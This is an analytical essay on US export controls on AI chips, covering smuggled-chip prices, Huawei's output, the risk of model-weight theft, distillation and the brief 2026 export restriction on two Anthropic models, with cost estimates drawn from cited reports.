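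Supplier support matters more for the machines that make chips. Steinfeld recounts that within days of the October 2022 rules, American suppliers stopped installing equipment in Chinese factories and withdrew their workers. A chipmaker cannot replace that support by ordering a few spare parts.

The risk of prosecution falls mainly on intermediaries. American export law applies to the goods wherever they are, so BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but imprisoning that reseller requires an arrest and often an extradition. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a broker who stays in Shenzhen has much less to fear than one who lives in California or travels through Singapore. Banks and landlords outside China also have reason to avoid these deals, and FDD argues that their caution further reduces supply.

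Much of this risk is already in the price of a smuggled chip. If customs officers seize one shipment in ten, a smuggler has to charge 11 per cent more to break even, and will want something extra for the chance of prison. An analyst who adds a sum for the smuggler's legal risk to the black-market price counts that risk twice. The price does leave out the buyer's losses, such as a deposit for servers that never arrive or a data centre that stands half empty.

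### What would count against the controls

Critics can object that controls can never fail the cost standard. If the controls do not have to stop the chips, their defenders can describe any leak as a cost and any Chinese success as delayed.

Some defenders' arguments are open to the objection. The persistence of leakage and a black market proves very little, though FDD claims it "proves that export controls bite". A black market would also exist if smuggling added only 5 per cent to the price of a chip, and controls that weak would be close to worthless by FDD's own standard. FDD also calls the late arrival of Chinese systems "exactly the intended outcome", but Chinese developers might have been late without the controls.

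The standard is falsifiable if its users say in advance what they expect to see. Controls that impose serious costs should make restricted chips much more expensive in China. The controls would be failing if smugglers sold thousands of current chips a month at close to the American price. Black-market prices in late 2026 were far above that, but a high price is not enough evidence by itself, because it may apply only to the last few chips a buyer needs. In the example, the last chip costs 3 while the average is 1.72.

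A cheap and practically unlimited source of compute would be just as damaging, even if smuggled chips stayed expensive. One sign of it would be that Chinese developers stopped treating compute as scarce and left chips idle. Their purchases of expensive Chinese-made chips are a less reliable sign, because Beijing encourages firms to buy them for its own reasons. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has described the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim. This is some evidence that the controls were working, though a founder may also find the embargo a convenient explanation for falling short.

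Lin and Heim argue that controls impose "cumulative constraints" and need time to take effect. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100 chips before the restrictions began, and it trained the model that made it famous on H800s, which remained legal until October 2023. The argument was a fair response to DeepSeek's success in February 2025, but it cannot hold indefinitely. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, as RAND's figures suggest, a chip bought in October 2023 delivers about a third as much per dollar as one bought in December 2026. If a Chinese laboratory could still keep level with the American leaders by then using only its old chips, that would be strong evidence against the controls.

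The controls could also fail by costing the United States too much. Mahnken (2017), in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, says that a successful strategy should impose costs on the rival out of proportion to the cost of imposing them, and should leave the rival with fewer options. He judged that recent American strategy in general performed poorly by these tests. The costs of the controls include lost American sales and the budget of BIS; the Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027.

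Other writers judge export controls negatively by the policy's own aims. Chatham House expects export controls alone to largely fail to slow China down. Steinfeld also accepts the aims for the sake of argument, and grants that the controls appear to have had a significant effect on China's chip industry. But Steinfeld concludes that in many ways they miss their objectives or risk doing so, partly because they push Chinese firms and officials to invest more at home.

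Delay remains the hardest part to test, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. Comparing work that needs a lot of compute with work that needs little can narrow the question. If the controls are causing the delay, Chinese developers should be furthest behind in the largest training runs and in serving huge numbers of users, and least behind in small models and algorithms. An equal gap everywhere would suggest another cause. Sanders observes that Chinese firms short of chips have concentrated on the cheaper, less capable end of the market. That fits the prediction, but the firms might have chosen the same customers without any controls, because those customers care most about price.

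## The case that raising a rival's costs backfires

Some opponents accept that export controls make AI development slower and more expensive for China, but think the controls still leave the United States worse off. They argue that Chinese companies cut off from American chips spend their money on Chinese ones, that engineers short of compute learn to use it more efficiently, and that American companies and allies bear too much of the cost.

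*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a spring 2025 commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues mainly from the customers that American firms lose. It calls cutting those firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Chatham House puts more weight on efficiency. Nvidia's leaders argued for years that the United States was giving away a market. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

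### The cost-exchange test

A policy of imposing costs pays only if the rival's loss, weighted by its importance, exceeds one's own. As a formula, the policy passes if

w × (C − B) > U

where C is the cost to the rival, B is whatever the rival gains by adapting, and U is the cost to the United States and its allies. The weight w is how much the United States values a dollar of Chinese loss compared with a dollar of its own.

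Suppose controls cost China $30 billion, Chinese chipmakers gain $10 billion from the extra business, and American firms lose $12 billion. China's net loss is $20 billion, so the policy passes if w, the value placed on a dollar of Chinese loss relative to a dollar of American loss, is above 0.6. A person who cares only about American income sets w at zero and rejects the policy. Someone who expects AI to decide wars might set it at five and support the policy. These two people can disagree about the controls even if they agree on every dollar figure.

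If B is larger than C, the rival ends up better off, and no positive weight can make the policy worthwhile. Critics who cite Chinese chipmakers and efficient engineers are claiming that B is large, while those who cite Nvidia's lost sales are claiming that U is large.

### Money and customers for Chinese chipmakers

Chinese spending on AI chips is shifting to domestic suppliers. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, earned $7.5 billion from them in 2025 and expects $12 billion in 2026, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. In early December 2026, Reuters reported that three of China's largest technology companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers (republished by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about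 $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips, and may move as much as half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rental. The companies were responding to the November rule on remote access, and had not settled the amounts because they did not know how strictly Washington would enforce it.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to build this industry anyway, and ITIF's own figures support them. Beijing set up a chip investment fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another of 204 billion in 2019, both before the October 2022 rules. It added a third in 2024 of 344 billion, about as much as the first two combined. Funding was growing before the controls and grew somewhat faster afterwards, which is weak evidence that the controls increased it.

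But this reply leaves out the role of customers. A state fund can pay for a factory, but it can't easily supply demanding customers, and Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia while they could get it. Epoch AI describes how developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips could help improve them. The developers find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the next chips suit the developers better. Nvidia built much of its software advantage this way. Epoch AI thinks the process has barely started in China. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

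The stronger reply is that Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, however much money they have, because nobody will sell to them. Without those machines, SMIC probably cannot get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030. The Reuters sources said that domestic factories could not keep up with orders, and three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Some of the money that would have gone to Nvidia will therefore go unspent, at least for now.

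ITIF supports the controls on chipmaking machines, arguing that it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It would prefer to withhold the machines but sell China most of the chips, so that Huawei lacks both the tools to make chips and the customers to buy them. The drawback is that these sales would give China more compute. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. A government deciding whether to sell the chips has to weigh the AI models China could develop in the next few years against the chips it could make in the next decade.

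### What Huawei can make

McGuire forecast that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures are deliberately generous to Huawei and are based on it making two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes half as many chips and produces under 3 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

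Epoch AI reaches nearly the same share for 2026 by a different method, adding up the memory that Huawei can get. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total.

Huawei has done better than McGuire's median case in both years. Epoch AI puts its 2025 output at 800,000 chips, twice the median figure, and its 2026 estimate is half as high again as McGuire's. That looks like successful substitution until one asks where the parts came from. High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest of them, and Epoch AI divides the 2026 chips by the memory they use:

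| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

ITIF had presented Huawei's 910C chip as a sign that China was catching up, but a later teardown found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Much of Huawei's early growth therefore came from leakage through other routes, and the stockpile will probably run out in 2026. About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

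If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects it to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much memory as it could get at home would raise that to 11 per cent and cost more than $40 billion. Even if Chinese memory production grew eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

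The research firm Bernstein forecasts, according to Forkast, that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market will rise from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027, and that domestic capacity will exceed demand by 2028. The rising share is compatible with Epoch AI's figures. If a country buys 100 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones in one year, then 25 foreign and 30 domestic the next, the domestic share rises from 17 to 55 per cent even though total purchases fall by more than half. The 2028 forecast is harder to reconcile with McGuire's expectation that China's shortage will get worse as demand grows. It could come true in a weak sense if "demand" meant only what customers would order at Huawei's prices and performance.

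Huawei's published plans would not close the gap with Nvidia soon. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak arithmetic speed of the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the ratio between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 in 2027. The first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, is due in late 2028. Huawei compensates by linking thousands of chips together, which uses a lot of electricity. Its 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware.

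After 2030 the forecast is much less certain. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, and says its first phone chip made this way has 54 per cent more transistors in the same area. The controls leave most of the bonding tools this requires unrestricted. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such tools, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Stacking is some of the best evidence for the critics, because the controls gave Huawei a reason to develop a technique that might remain useful after the company gets better lithography. But Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, two years before Huawei's first stacked Ascend.

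### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

American law is only one reason Chinese companies buy Chinese chips. In August 2026 Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s, according to Fadilpasic, although Washington would have allowed each company 100,000. Beijing let them use the chips only in Hong Kong. Deliveries must have grown afterwards, because Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that included August. Spread over those 20,000 chips alone, that would come to $120,000 each, three times what Epoch AI estimates a newer B300 costs.

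McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation fitted Washington's later offer of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, but it fits less well now that Beijing has restricted the H200 too. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips, but it may also want to reserve customers for Huawei.

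If Beijing is turning away good chips to protect its own chipmakers, that supports both sides of the argument. Beijing must value the protection, and US controls provide more of it without political harm to Beijing. But Beijing could keep protecting Huawei even if Washington lifted every control, so Nvidia would not get its old market back. The strictest American rules may matter most to companies that Beijing would otherwise have left alone, such as those renting Nvidia chips abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule that "it sets everyone back in China".

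### Efficiency under scarcity

Chatham House argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to hardware limits "rather than being inhibited by them". Its main example is DeepSeek, whose gains it attributes to better memory management and synthetic data (training material that a model generates). When chips are scarce, an engineer who halves the compute needed for a training run gives the company computing capacity it could not have bought.

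For the controls to backfire in this way, scarcity has to improve efficiency enough to make up for the lost compute. Tencent's plans give an idea of how much. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950DT provides 0.10 trillion operations a second per dollar, compared with 0.34 for an Nvidia B300. If Tencent moved half its Nvidia budget to the Ascend, it would get about 35 per cent less compute for the same money, and its engineers would have to make their methods 1.5 times as efficient to make up the difference.

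That gain is small in a field where efficiency triples every year even at the slowest rate Barnett cites. Ordinary progress would produce it in five months, but that progress would have happened without the controls, so scarcity has to produce the gain on top of it. American laboratories also have good reason to economise, because Nvidia can barely meet their demand.

Efficient methods also help whoever has more compute. Suppose American developers have ten units of compute and Chinese developers have one, and a Chinese laboratory finds a way to get twice as much from each unit. If it keeps the method secret, the American advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. If it publishes, as Chinese laboratories often do, the Americans copy the method and the advantage returns to tenfold. Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier", meaning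 that training the most advanced models takes both.

Chatham House could answer that China's absolute level of capability still rises when everyone becomes more efficient. That matters a lot to a government trying to deny China a particular dangerous capability, but much less to one trying to stay ahead. Chatham House also thinks the race depends increasingly on how quickly companies and the public adopt AI, and that small, cheap models make adoption easier. This is its best point, though serving hundreds of millions of users takes a lot of chips even when each answer needs little compute.

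The case of Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, shows why adaptation is hard to judge from outside. Fadilpasic cites Zhipu's one-gigawatt data centre, which uses no Nvidia chips, as a sign that Chinese companies can manage without them. But by late November 2026 the company was behind schedule on its next flagship model, which Reuters attributed to the new limits on overseas rental.

### What the United States loses

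China has become a small part of Nvidia's business. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Licensed chips sold to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of the total. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company stopped these shipments in November without giving a reason, even though Washington still allowed them.

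The loss looks much larger when measured by China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, which McGuire puts at 20 to 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, China would have added about $28 billion to the latest quarter's revenue. The true loss is probably far smaller, because Nvidia is short of chips and memory and can sell most of what it does not sell to China to other customers. If supply catches up with demand, however, lost Chinese orders will reduce Nvidia's revenue by more.

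ITIF's larger worry is that American companies need global sales to pay for research. Nvidia does not currently have this problem. In the same quarter, it spent $9.2 billion on all its operating expenses, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. The $5.5 billion charge it warned of in April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, is less than a tenth of its latest quarterly profit. Investors also do not have to wait for sales to China to resume before they see growth. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that management raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70 to about 75 per cent, five days after Huang's resignation.

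ITIF concedes, however, that the equipment controls it favours impose real costs on American and allied firms, including toolmakers. Chatham House says abrupt changes in US policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their industries. Neither estimates the size of these losses. Enforcement is cheap by comparison. The $450 million requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 equals about nine hours of Nvidia's revenue. Exporters' own spending on compliance is additional.

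A single chip gives a clearer comparison than these totals. Suppose the controls stop a Chinese company from buying a B300 for $40,000. Matching its arithmetic speed takes 6.75 Huawei Ascend 950DTs, which cost about $135,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, so the buyer pays $95,000 more. If a third of Huawei's price is profit that stays in China, the country loses $50,000. Nvidia, with a gross margin of about 75 per cent, loses at most $30,000, and loses nothing if another customer buys the chip at the same price. The controls pass the cost-exchange test if w is above 0.6 when Nvidia loses the full $30,000, and at any positive w when it loses nothing.

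The result changes for work that depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, which includes much of answering users' questions. Two 950DTs match a B300's memory speed and together cost the same $40,000. The Chinese buyer then loses nothing, Huawei gains a customer, and the controls have backfired unless Nvidia can sell the B300 to someone else. Supply limits this effect, because the 320,000 chips of this type that Epoch AI expects in 2026 can replace only 160,000 B300s.

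### Production figures that would settle the dispute

The most informative number is how many AI chips China makes without foreign memory. Huawei will probably have used up its stockpile by 2027. If it makes two million chips that year, as in McGuire's median case, and nearly all of them contain Chinese memory, substitution is happening faster than the equipment controls were supposed to allow. If output falls below the 1.5 million estimated for 2026, much of the earlier growth came from the stockpile.

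Memory production will give an earlier signal. Epoch AI's forecast assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raises its production of high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The yield, or share of working memory from each wafer, matters just as much. Faster growth or better yields would strengthen the critics' case.

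Figures for SMIC's processor output can mislead, because processor dies are of little use for the most demanding AI work without fast memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 80,000 in 2027, and says that its full advanced capacity could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year.

Sales of Chinese chips outside China would test ITIF's prediction that foreign customers will turn to Chinese suppliers. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia who can get Nvidia chips have no patriotic reason to choose Huawei, so large orders from them for Huawei chips would show that those chips had become competitive.

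We can't tell from these figures how many chips Huawei would have made without the chip controls. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are now moving spending to Huawei, which will partly test whether the controls helped it. If memory is the limit, their money will raise Huawei's prices and lengthen its waiting list in 2027 without adding many chips. If output rises well beyond what forecasters expected from the memory supply, the extra customers probably helped, and the controls will have helped fund some of China's progress.

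## Chips leak one at a time, but model weights can leak all at once

A rival's gain from smuggled chips depends on how many it gets. If smugglers take 10,000 chips from a stock of a million, the rival gains 1 per cent of what the owner had. But if a company keeps a hundred copies of a model's weights, a thief who gets one copy has the whole model.

A smuggled chip also does one job at a time. While a company in Shenzhen is using it, a company in Beijing can't, and after some years it breaks or becomes too slow to be worth its electricity. Weights are a file, and a terabyte of them fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once someone has stolen them, making another copy costs almost nothing, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there.

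Leaked weights are also harder to recover from. In sorting the ways governments could lose control of AI by how hard each would be to reverse, Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible". When police break up a smuggling ring, the rival keeps the chips it has but gets no more from that source, whereas arresting someone who stole weights doesn't remove the copies. Barnett also says that a government might be unable to prove to other states that it had deleted every copy of a model, even if it had.

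These differences make leak-proof denial a more suitable aim for weights than for chips. The defence of leaky chip controls relied on each route having a limited capacity, and no such limit applies to a stolen file. The weakest-link criticism is also stronger for weights, because a rival that wants a leading American model can take it from whichever company guards its weights worst.

### How long a model stays out of a thief's hands

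Suppose thieves succeed in stealing a model 0.3 times a year on average, for example because they make six serious attempts a year and each has a 5 per cent chance. If r is the yearly rate and t the time in years, the probability that nobody has stolen the model yet is

P = e^(−r × t)

At a rate of 0.3, the model has an 86 per cent chance of staying protected for six months and a 41 per cent chance of staying protected for three years. The table gives the results for other rates.

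| Successful thefts per year | Protected for six months | For one year | For three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 74% | 41% |
| 1.2 (four companies at 0.3 each) | 55% | 30% | 3% |

Someone who needs 90 per cent confidence for six months can accept a rate of about 0.21. The same confidence for three years requires a rate of 0.035, one-sixth as high.

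The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has published a reliable rate. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) reports that the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked beyond recovery. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. These known cases are a minimum, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

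The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that attempts are independent, but neither is quite true. A model probably attracts the most effort when it is new, and its owner may improve security after a scare. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so the risk in the third year may depend on a security failure in the first. The row for four companies also assumes that thefts from different companies are independent, but a flaw in software they all use could expose them together.

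The formula also treats every theft as equally bad, whenever it happens, but under the cost standard a late theft matters less. Suppose a rival would need a year to build an equally good model by itself. Stealing the model after eleven months would save the rival only one month. At a theft rate of 0.3 per year, the owner can expect to have the model to itself for (1 − e^(−0.3)) ÷ 0.3 = 0.86 years, or a little over ten months. Mediocre security preserves most of the delay in this case, although it would probably fail to protect the same model for three years.

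That calculation no longer holds when a single theft has irreversible effects. The thief may publish the weights for anyone to use. The harm may also persist after better models appear, since a model that can help design a pathogen is just as useful for that three years later. And a model that can do AI research may help the thief build its successor, in which case the head start lasts longer than the calculation assumes. In these cases the 41 per cent is the relevant figure. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the weights of the most advanced models from terrorists for much the same reason that governments guard other weapons secrets.

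### What the thief still has to pay for

Running stolen weights takes chips. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments. At half a cent, the service described earlier, in which 500 million people each use 20,000 fragments a day, would cost $50 million a day. Less than two days of that service would use up the money saved by not having to train GPT-4. These prices are old, but they show why stealing a model doesn't relieve a rival's shortage of chips, so controls on compute limit how widely it can use the stolen model.

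That limit does not apply to small uses. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, and a full attempt cost about £65. At that price, a chip shortage would hardly hinder a hacking group with a stolen model.

A stolen model also goes out of date, and its value depends on what else the thief could have used. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to publish its weights that month. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten with their safeguards switched off, as a thief might run them. Stealing one of those models in July would therefore have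 helped an attacker a lot. It would help much less once a freely available model could do the same, and the thief would have to steal a newer model to keep up.

So the cost standard still works against a thief who wants to compete with American companies across a whole economy, since that thief needs many chips and a steady supply of new models. It works badly against one who wants a model for a single dangerous use that takes a few servers.

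### Security levels and the attacker's budget

Even the usual measure of security for model weights is based on the resources an attacker would need to steal them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and sorted attackers into five classes by their funding, skill, workforce, infrastructure and existing access. They defined each of five security levels by the class of attacker it should keep out.

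According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, level 1 is enough against amateurs and level 3 against criminal syndicates or insiders. Level 5, the highest, is for companies that are a state's priority targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write out requirements for that level, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers, which is not a guarantee against theft.

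RAND warns against putting a simple price on an attack, because a state can reuse tools and staff it has already paid for. If it spends $50 million on a capability and uses it against fifty targets, the average cost is $1 million per target, and the extra cost of the fifty-first may be much lower. A company that judges its security by the cost of building such a capability from scratch will therefore overestimate how secure it is. RAND's scores also describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, so a state that keeps trying has better odds than its score for one operation.

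Leading American companies are at about the middle of the scale. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (relayed in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said that level was "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China.

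Anthropic disputes how the report characterised the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise score. But Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no leading developer, including Anthropic, had good enough security for its most capable models. The dispute is therefore over whether Anthropic fully meets level 3, with little disagreement that a determined state could get past its security.

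Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models above a certain capability. The recommendation applies once models can either replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic does not commit to meeting it alone, arguing that if one careful developer stops to improve its protection while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace.

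In the four-company example, if one company made its weights perfectly safe and the others changed nothing, the chance that all four models stayed protected from theft for three years would rise only from 3 to 7 per cent. The argument supports common rules at least as well as it supports waiting. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise want Washington to treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A company that pays for better security bears the full cost, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

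Higher security levels are hard to reach partly because companies earn money by keeping their models online. RAND points out that this limits how far they can isolate the weights. It still thinks weights are easier to protect than training data or a model's design, because the weights file is large and few people need to read all of it.

Know-how is harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's method to the techniques that make models better, and finds that some can be passed on in a brief conversation. An engineer who changes jobs takes many of them along. Like weights, an idea can spread without the owner losing it, but the recipient needs skill to apply it and compute to train a model, so a leaked idea saves time but doesn't provide a finished model. Protecting know-how from the most capable states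 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Those measures would slow down research, and a company could lose more of its lead that way than through leaks. Companies are starting with hiring. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies.

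### Distillation

Distillation falls between smuggled chips and stolen weights. A rival trains its own model on the original model's answers without obtaining the weights, so the capability leaks gradually, query by query. The owner can count queries, charge for them, and refuse customers it suspects. If the owner cuts a rival off partway through, the rival has only the answers it has already collected.

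Raising the price of a model's output does little by itself to stop a rival from training on it. If a rival wants 10 billion word fragments of output and the owner charges $25 per million, the rival pays $250,000. Even if countermeasures quadruple that cost, $1 million is very little next to the cost of training a leading model. Countermeasures do more good if they reduce the number of answers a rival can collect, or delay the collection until the model is no longer new. Nusca (2026) reported in September that Anthropic included anti-distillation mechanisms in the 5.1 versions of its Fable and Mythos models.

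Once the rival has finished training, it has an ordinary file of weights that it can copy freely or publish, so the leak is no longer limited by the number of queries. A company that distils a dangerous ability and then releases the weights makes that ability available to everyone, even if it paid for each answer it trained on. The cost standard therefore suits the collection of answers, but a distilled model with a dangerous ability raises the same problem as a stolen one.

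In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned about the practice (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The agencies named six China-based companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They accused the companies of large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

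People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to one unnamed US official, Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, attributes the narrow gap to talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation. Anthropic sells the models in question and competes with the companies it accuses, so it has reasons to stress the loopholes and distillation.

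The size of the Chinese lag cannot settle this, because talent, smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation would all shorten it. A change in only one of them would be more informative. If Chinese models fell further behind after American companies made distillation harder, while the Chinese companies' compute stayed the same, that would suggest distillation had mattered a lot. But the new limits on overseas compute took effect in November 2026, only about two months after Anthropic introduced its countermeasures, so either could explain a larger lag in 2027.

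Chip controls still matter when a rival uses distillation, because the rival has to train a model on the answers. Anthropic argues that distilling effectively takes a minimum amount of compute. If so, a rival with fewer chips would benefit less from the same answers. Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, which would add legal risk.

### Export licences for models

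Export licensing can control whether a company sends its weights to a foreign data centre or customer. It does little about theft, because it relies on exporters to apply for licences. Washington has used export controls on finished models once, in June 2026, and those controls went beyond weights to restrict who could use the models at all.

The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which binds only the company that receives it, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown. Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the order to the ability to find security flaws. Anthropic said an earlier preview version had found serious ones in all the major browsers and operating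 systems by itself.

The restriction lasted less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his second letter, which exempted trusted partners, that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks and had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that BIS then withdrew all controls on both models after evaluating the risk of diversion.

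The letter achieved denial while it was in force, because Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. But it also did serious harm to American allies. Axios reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied businesses and governments lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. A ban on all foreign use also blocks distillation and misuse by foreign customers, but it treats every customer as a possible leak. If the concern is a few dangerous uses, restricting only those uses does much less harm.

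The legal basis for the letter is also uncertain. Export rules cover the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign person, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting someone use a model counts, since BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop items the rules already cover. The essay's answer is that the letter named the models, not particular outputs. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government withdrew the controls before any court ruled on the question.

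There is still no general licensing rule for model weights, and such a rule could not recover weights that a developer has already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips needed to run the models at scale are an obvious candidate.

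## What smuggled-chip prices reveal about the cost imposed

Dealers in Shenzhen quote prices for smuggled servers, and those quotes are the most direct evidence of how much money the controls cost a Chinese buyer. On the grey market, a restricted server in China cost about 1.1 times its US price in late 2025 and more than 5 times its US price in November 2026. It is harder to work out how much of that rise the controls caused.

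### Prices from July 2025 to December 2026

Most of the evidence on smuggled-chip prices comes from reporters who spoke to traders and other industry sources. In July 2025 the Financial Times found servers built on the B200, the B300's predecessor, on sale in China at about 50 per cent above the standard price. Digitimes' *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, which relays the report, adds that vendors advertised the servers openly on social media and offered after-sales support. Lahiri (2026), in *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market*, reports the same premium for H200 servers in January 2026.

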